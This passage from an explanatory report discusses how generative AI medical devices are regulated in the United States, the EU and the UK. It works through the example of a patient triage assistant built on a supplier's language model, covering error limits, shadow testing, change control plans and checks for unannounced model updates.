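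Suppliers may have little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Manufacturers could create an incentive by choosing suppliers that file, if several adequate models are available.

### Comments on the paper and later proposals

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500. *GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes the advice in them as widely differing. Much of the disagreement is about how to define risk and who should be held responsible for errors.

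In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, warning that without them two manufacturers could place similar products differently on the axes. It also worries that sharp boundaries might lead a company to redesign its product to fall just inside the easier category without making it safer. The Chamber thinks the axes should guide what evidence and safeguards a product needs, while existing law continues to determine its legal class.

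The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The contrast is fair, since a doctor reviews the first tool's output before any treatment. But the second tool's user may have nobody to check its recommendation, which is the situation the FDA is worried about.

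The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants manufacturers to show how well a product does each intended task, where it fails and what uncertainty remains, without implying that the product has a person's general competence. Bean and colleagues' results on triage and diagnosis support this. The FDA could meet the objection and keep its ten abilities if a passing score counted only for the tasks in the product's intended use.

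Healthcare providers' associations want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But a device can have two makers, the company that sells the medical product and the company that supplies the model. The seller may know no more about the model's weights than the hospital does, and the supplier may never have tested the model for that medical use.

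Some of these disputes predate the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry's association, AdvaMed, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. Device companies opposed new requirements. The FDA would demand monitoring in return for accepting less evidence before release, so this trade may be harder to agree on than it looks.

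On 29 October, Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, its main proposals include pre-agreed plans for software changes, review of low- and moderate-risk software by outside organisations, a trial of better monitoring after release, and a public meeting on who should pay when AI harms a patient. The FDA could also review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft is open for comment until 1 December, and its future is uncertain because Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year.

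The American Medical Association published a brief on liability the same day. According to Mintz's summary, unclear rules could mean that physicians are blamed even when they had no real chance to supervise or overrule an AI system, and that injured patients go without compensation.

### Generative devices in the United States

In 2026 the FDA gave at least two generative products Breakthrough Device designation, which gives companies closer contact with the agency while they develop promising devices for serious conditions. Cognita Chest X-Ray received it in March, and Aidoc announced the designation of First Read in June. Both products draft preliminary findings from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The designation is not clearance or approval, so it doesn't allow a company to sell the device.

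Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics says the agency cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, on 23 December 2025 (K253281). In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The two statements may be compatible. A company can obtain clearance before it starts selling, and Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If the language model handles only the conversation with the patient and ordinary rules determine the treatment, people can reasonably disagree about whether the regulated function is generative. A hospital can look up the clearance number in the FDA's public database and read the intended use before relying on either account.

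UpDoc's design, as Innolitics describes it, resembles the arrangement suggested for methotrexate in the previous section, in which a model handles language and a readable rule makes the decision. Clearing such a product would not set a precedent for a model that makes the decision itself.

### The European Union

In the EU, a language model is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the manufacturer's documents and quality system before issuing a certificate.

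The manufacturer has to analyse the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is demanding for a general language model, because it is foreseeable that a pharmacist who has used a chat window for methotrexate will also ask it about lithium. The manufacturer therefore has to block such questions, show that the answers are safe, or otherwise control the risk. A form that accepts only methotrexate prescriptions would make the analysis much shorter.

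The EU's AI Act also classes most AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk. Their manufacturers will have to keep logs, provide for human oversight and tell users about the system's accuracy and known limitations. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Outside the high-risk rules, the Act also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

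The Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models certain technical information, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data. Suppliers of some open models are exempt. A European manufacturer is therefore often entitled to know a model's architecture, but this duty doesn't give it a right to the weights.

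At least one language-model product has a European certificate, according to its manufacturer. Prof. Valmed, a German system that answers health professionals' questions from a collection of medical sources, obtained a CE mark in class IIb in 2025. The certificate covers the product for its intended use and doesn't extend to other companies' products built on the same model.

### The United Kingdom

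The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. As in the United States, two systems can therefore give a patient the same advice while only one has to meet device rules.

British rules are based on an older EU directive and put much software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare conformity without outside examination. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work out how to assess difficult products, including some with language models. Taking part doesn't authorise a product. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for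 AI in healthcare.

### A triage assistant built on a supplier's model

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a triage assistant for a hospital's website. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant asks questions and then recommends an ambulance, a same-day appointment, a routine appointment or care at home. The language model runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier has disclosed the model's architecture but not its weights.

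A wrong answer from the assistant could be fatal, so it would rank high on the FDA's consequences axis. On the other axis, it would rank well above software that only provides information, because it tells patients what to do. The US exemption for decision support doesn't apply because the users are patients. In the EU, the assistant would probably fall into one of the higher classes because of what could happen if it missed an emergency.

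The manufacturer specifies a narrow intended use. The assistant is for adults, works in English, and doesn't diagnose illnesses or recommend medicines. Software around the model enforces these limits where it can. For example, it asks for the patient's age, and it directs anyone who mentions certain symptoms, such as crushing chest pain, to emergency care without waiting for the model's reply.

The disclosed architecture belongs in the file, where it supports a few specific claims.

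| Disclosed fact | What the manufacturer can conclude | What it still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts at most 32,000 tokens | The instructions and the whole conversation must fit within that limit | Whether the model uses a symptom mentioned at the start |
| Some layers keep a running summary instead of using attention | Long conversations need particular attention in testing | How often the model loses a detail |
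| Number and size of the layers | Roughly how much computing each reply needs | Whether the reply is right |

The manufacturer cannot tell from any of these facts whether the assistant will send a woman with a sudden, severe headache to hospital or advise her to lie down. It needs to test the finished assistant, beginning with a large set of messages in patients' own words, each paired with clinicians' judgements of the care that person needed.

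The score has to count both missed emergencies and unnecessary ambulances. In a test with 200 emergencies and 1,800 other cases, an assistant that always calls an ambulance misses no emergencies but sends 1,800 unnecessary ambulances. One that misses 4 emergencies and sends 90 unnecessary ambulances may be far more useful, but clinicians have to decide whether missing 4 is acceptable, and for which patients. The manufacturer should set limits for both kinds of error before the test.

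It could then run the assistant in shadow mode, where patients would write to the assistant but nurses would decide on their care without seeing its recommendation. This would show how the assistant handles real messages, but not whether patients follow its advice. A prospective study would be needed to test that, with nurses ready to step in if a patient in danger decided to stay at home.

The file should also list the model version, instructions, sampling settings and the person who reviews complaints, and include the supplier's promise to announce changes. Without that promise, the manufacturer can't show that the assistant on the website is still the one it tested.

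Six months after release, the supplier announces a new version with the same architecture. The manufacturer still has to test it, because an unchanged architecture doesn't prove that the model is the same.

In the United States, a manufacturer can prepare for changes to its model with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects, the tests it will run and the results it will require. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new one. In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests using the original benchmark results as the baseline for such tests, and separately asks how to control changes that come from a supplier.

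The manufacturer keeps patients on the old version while it tests the new one on the same 2,000 cases, ideally together with fresh cases that the supplier can't have seen. The old version missed 4 emergencies, spread across different groups of patients. The new one misses 3, all among the 20 emergencies in people over 80. The new version would pass if the plan limited only the total number of missed emergencies, but a limit for each important group would at least stop the release until clinicians had looked at more cases.

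The tests should include some messages unrelated to choosing a level of care, in case fine-tuning has changed answers on other subjects. If the new version fails, the manufacturer can change its own instructions and test again. The plan does not cover using the new version to recommend medicines as well, because that is a new intended use and needs its own application. In the EU, the manufacturer would have to ask its notified body about any substantial change.

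The supplier might also change the model without announcing it. To detect this, Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of cases every night. Because sampling alone can change some answers, the manufacturer would have to compare any differences with those between two runs of the same version on the same cases. A small set of cases will still miss changes that affect only rare messages.

The manufacturer's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each version available until the manufacturer has finished testing its replacement. Otherwise the manufacturer could have to switch the assistant off, and the hospital would need enough nurses to answer the patients.
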